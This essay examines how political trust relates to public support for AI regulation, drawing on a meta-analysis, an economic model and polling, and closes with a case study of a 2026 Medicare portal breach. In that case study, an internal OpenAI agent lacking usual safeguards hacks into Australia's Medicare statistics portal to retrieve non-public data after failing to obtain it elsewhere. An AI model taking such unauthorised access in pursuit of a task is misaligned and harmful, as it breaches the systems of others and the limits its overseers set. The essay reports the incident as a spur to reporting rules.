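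Greece shows how long a collapse in trust can last. The share of Greeks who tended to trust their government fell to 7% in 2012, during the country's depression, and has not exceeded 37% since, against an average of 44% before 2008. Greek governments nevertheless cut spending, modernised the management of public money and ran budget surpluses before interest payments in many of the years after 2013. International bailouts required much of this. Greece's experience therefore shows that a government can carry out difficult and unpopular policies with very little trust if something else compels it to act, though it isn't evidence that distrust is harmless.

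### What political trust changes

If trust were essential to government, people with little of it should behave very differently from people with a lot. *Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) tested this by pooling 329 estimates from 61 papers, based on more than 3.6 million observations. Each estimate is a correlation between political trust and some outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Most of the estimates adjust for other differences between people.

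| Outcome | Average relationship with trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Following Covid-19 rules, and related attitudes | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Support for environmental policy | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Support for more generous immigration policy | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Voting in elections | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Support for government spending | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Voting for challenger parties | −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.03 |
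| Protests, boycotts and similar activity | 0.01 | not significant |

Across all outcomes, the correlations averaged 0.08 in size. Devine calls the relationships small to moderate and notes that other research on political attitudes finds effects of similar size, even for terrorist attacks (0.09 to 0.13). A correlation of 0.08 still leaves more than 99% of the variation unexplained.

By a rough calculation, if trust follows a bell curve, the fall in American trust from 40% to 27% between 2022 and 2026 is a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations. If trust affects support for AI rules as strongly as it seems to affect support for environmental policy, multiplying 0.36 by 0.09 gives a fall in support of 0.03 standard deviations, enough to reduce a majority of 60% to about 59%.

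Even that may overstate the effect of trust, because the relationship may not be causal. In Devine's data, 77% of the estimates come from surveys that questioned people once, and only 6% come from experiments. People may trust a government because they like its policies. But surveys measure trust imperfectly, which tends to make real relationships look weaker, and an average can hide large effects in particular places.

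The relationship between trust and behaviour varies by outcome, and this variation is more useful than the average. The relationship was strongest during the pandemic, when governments needed millions of people to stay at home or get vaccinated. Getting AI companies to comply with rules doesn't require that kind of mass cooperation. Researchers also expect trust to matter most when a policy requires a sacrifice from people or conflicts with their ideology, because people then need a reason to believe the sacrifice is worth it. Safety rules for frontier AI put most of the direct cost on companies. If the rules made popular chatbots noticeably slower or more expensive, trust might matter more.

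Devine also found that people with less trust were slightly less likely to vote and no more likely to protest. Public indifference may be more dangerous to an AI regulator than public anger, since a legislature can cut the budget of an agency that nobody defends.

### Why people may want regulation from a government they distrust

Devine's results suggest that distrust makes people slightly less willing to give government more to do. *Regulation and Distrust*, an influential 2010 study by Aghion, Algan and two other economists, suggests the opposite. It compared up to 57 countries and found that those where people distrusted one another regulated business more heavily. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps required to open a company. The relationship did not hold among poor countries alone.

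Their explanation is that people who expect companies to cheat or pollute want somebody to restrain them, even if the officials who do it take bribes. The economists set this out in a model. A share *α* of the population is honest. Anyone can found a company, which produces between 0 and 1 units of output, and a dishonest founder's company also does *e* units of damage to society. Without regulation everybody founds a company, so society's total gain or loss is:

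1/2 − (1 − *α*)*e*

With regulation, founders need an official's permission. Officials cannot tell which companies are harmful, so honest officials refuse everybody, and dishonest ones sell permits. Only dishonest founders pay, and the price keeps out the less productive half of them. The total becomes:

((1 − *α*)² / 2) × (3/4 − *e*)

Suppose each harmful company does 2 units of damage. In a country where 90% of people are honest, the total is +0.3 without regulation and just below zero with it, so voters choose not to regulate. Where only 20% are honest, the total is −1.1 without regulation and −0.4 with it. Even though four in five officials are corrupt, regulation prevents almost two-thirds of the loss because it stops most harmful companies from opening.

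In this model, regulation and distrust can also sustain each other. People who expect to live among bribe-takers see less reason to raise their children to be honest, so the next generation needs more regulation.

The model is deliberately crude. Its officials can only admit or refuse, whereas a real AI regulator might demand tests or delay a release. It also leaves out the possibility that a corrupt regulator would protect one company from its rivals. But it explains how a reasonable person could think badly of officials and still want them to have power over AI developers, if the potential damage is large enough.

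Surveys of individuals support part of this explanation. Aghion and colleagues analysed answers from more than 60,000 people to test whether those who distrusted various groups agreed more strongly, on a scale from 1 to 10, that "the government should take more responsibility". They compared people in the same country and controlled for age, education and income.

| Whom the person distrusts | Difference in support for government responsibility | Difference in belief that competition is harmful |
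|---|---|---|
| Major companies | +0.20 | +0.39 |
| Other people in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Civil servants | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.08 |

People who distrusted companies tended to want more from government, while distrust of civil servants made almost no difference. This is weaker than the idea that people turn to government because they distrust it, but it suggests that exposing officials' failures would not greatly reduce the demand for regulation. The effects are small, though, and a question about "responsibility" is partly about welfare rather than rules for business.

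By 2006, 81% of households in former communist countries said corruption had increased since 1989. Yet between 1990 and 2000, people there had become more hostile to competition relative to people in OECD countries, by about half a point on the ten-point scale. They may simply have been reacting to lost jobs and savings, which had causes besides corruption.

The two bodies of research mostly measure distrust of different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Devine looked at trust in politicians and political institutions, while the strongest results in the 2010 study concern trust in companies and other people. If both are right, publishing a government's failures should slightly reduce support for AI rules, and publishing AI companies' failures should increase it. Mass AI auditing would expose government failures in particular, because public bodies' records are public and companies'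 records mostly are not.

### Support for AI rules

American polls fit this account fairly well. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 62% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of adults held both views. The survey also found that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, so the condition that seems to matter most in the 2010 study was present too.

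Public concern about AI has not faded as trust in government has fallen. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% held this view, including majorities in both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want companies to slow down voluntarily, so these figures do not measure support for a law. They do make it unlikely that a politician would gain many votes by promising to leave AI companies alone.

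Most Americans see widespread corruption in both government (89%) and business (71%), according to Gallup, but the 18-point gap is the largest Gallup has recorded for the country. If AI companies became popular while government stayed unpopular, public demand for AI rules could weaken.

In other countries, more people expect their government to regulate AI well. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 42% of people thought their government would be likely to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately, about the same as in 2023. The figure was 60% in Switzerland, 54% in Australia, 30% in Ireland and 26% in Latvia. In South Korea it rose by 12 points in two years, so this kind of confidence can recover quickly. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (October 2025) is encouraging for the European Commission, since a median of 53% across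 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States.

In a direct test, researchers would show some people a confirmed failure by a regulator and then ask everyone how much power the regulator should have. The Dutch experiment with the financial regulator's errors nearly had this design, but it measured only trust. A person who thought the regulator incompetent could conclude either that it should do less or that it needs a bigger budget.

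### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In 2026, Australia had to respond to a failure that exposed both an AI company and a government agency. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian institute, it hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
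- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after going back over billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.
- **11 September:** Almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
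- **15 September:** They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
- **19 September:** By about this date, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute had learned of the breach.

About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 83 of those days, including 29 after it had documented the incident, and the government took the other nine. The government had also performed poorly, leaving a hole in a public website and then missing the message about it, but the anger was directed mainly at OpenAI. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach.

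Within days, ministers were considering mandatory reporting of such breaches and AI laws from 2027 (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another proposal was for a criminal offence of failing to prevent an incident (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government also announced a dedicated AI safety regulator (The Queenslander, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026) and promised what Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) calls "significant penalties" for companies. The bill should also require independent evaluations of models. It is not due until early 2027,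 and the government has not specified the penalties (Mills, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, 2026).

The official response was to propose a stronger regulator. That fits the idea that distrust of companies increases the demand for regulation, and it resembles what followed the British expenses scandal and the Snowden leak. But politicians made these decisions, and they had an obvious reason to draw attention to OpenAI's 83 days rather than their own nine. The public's reaction is harder to establish. The OECD interviewed Australians in late 2025, months before the breach, so the interviews show only that majorities at that time trusted the government and expected it to regulate new technology well. A government that few people trusted might have received more of the blame.

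The agencies involved also investigated themselves. Services Australia, which had overlooked the email, helped carry out the review. The government at first published the recommendations without the findings, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) has since put the full document online. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* has chapters on the government's escalation procedures and cyber security as well as AI companies, so it did not treat the breach as OpenAI's failure alone. The emails and texts became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Without her request, Australians would have known much more about the company's delay than about the government's.

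A reporting law would have shortened the delay without removing it. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of documenting the breach, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the agent broke in. Nobody at Services Australia had noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI found it only by searching its own logs. A regulator with severe penalties could force companies to report what they find, but it would also have to make sure that they keep looking. It would also need staff to read the reports it receives, especially once other people's AI systems start sending them.
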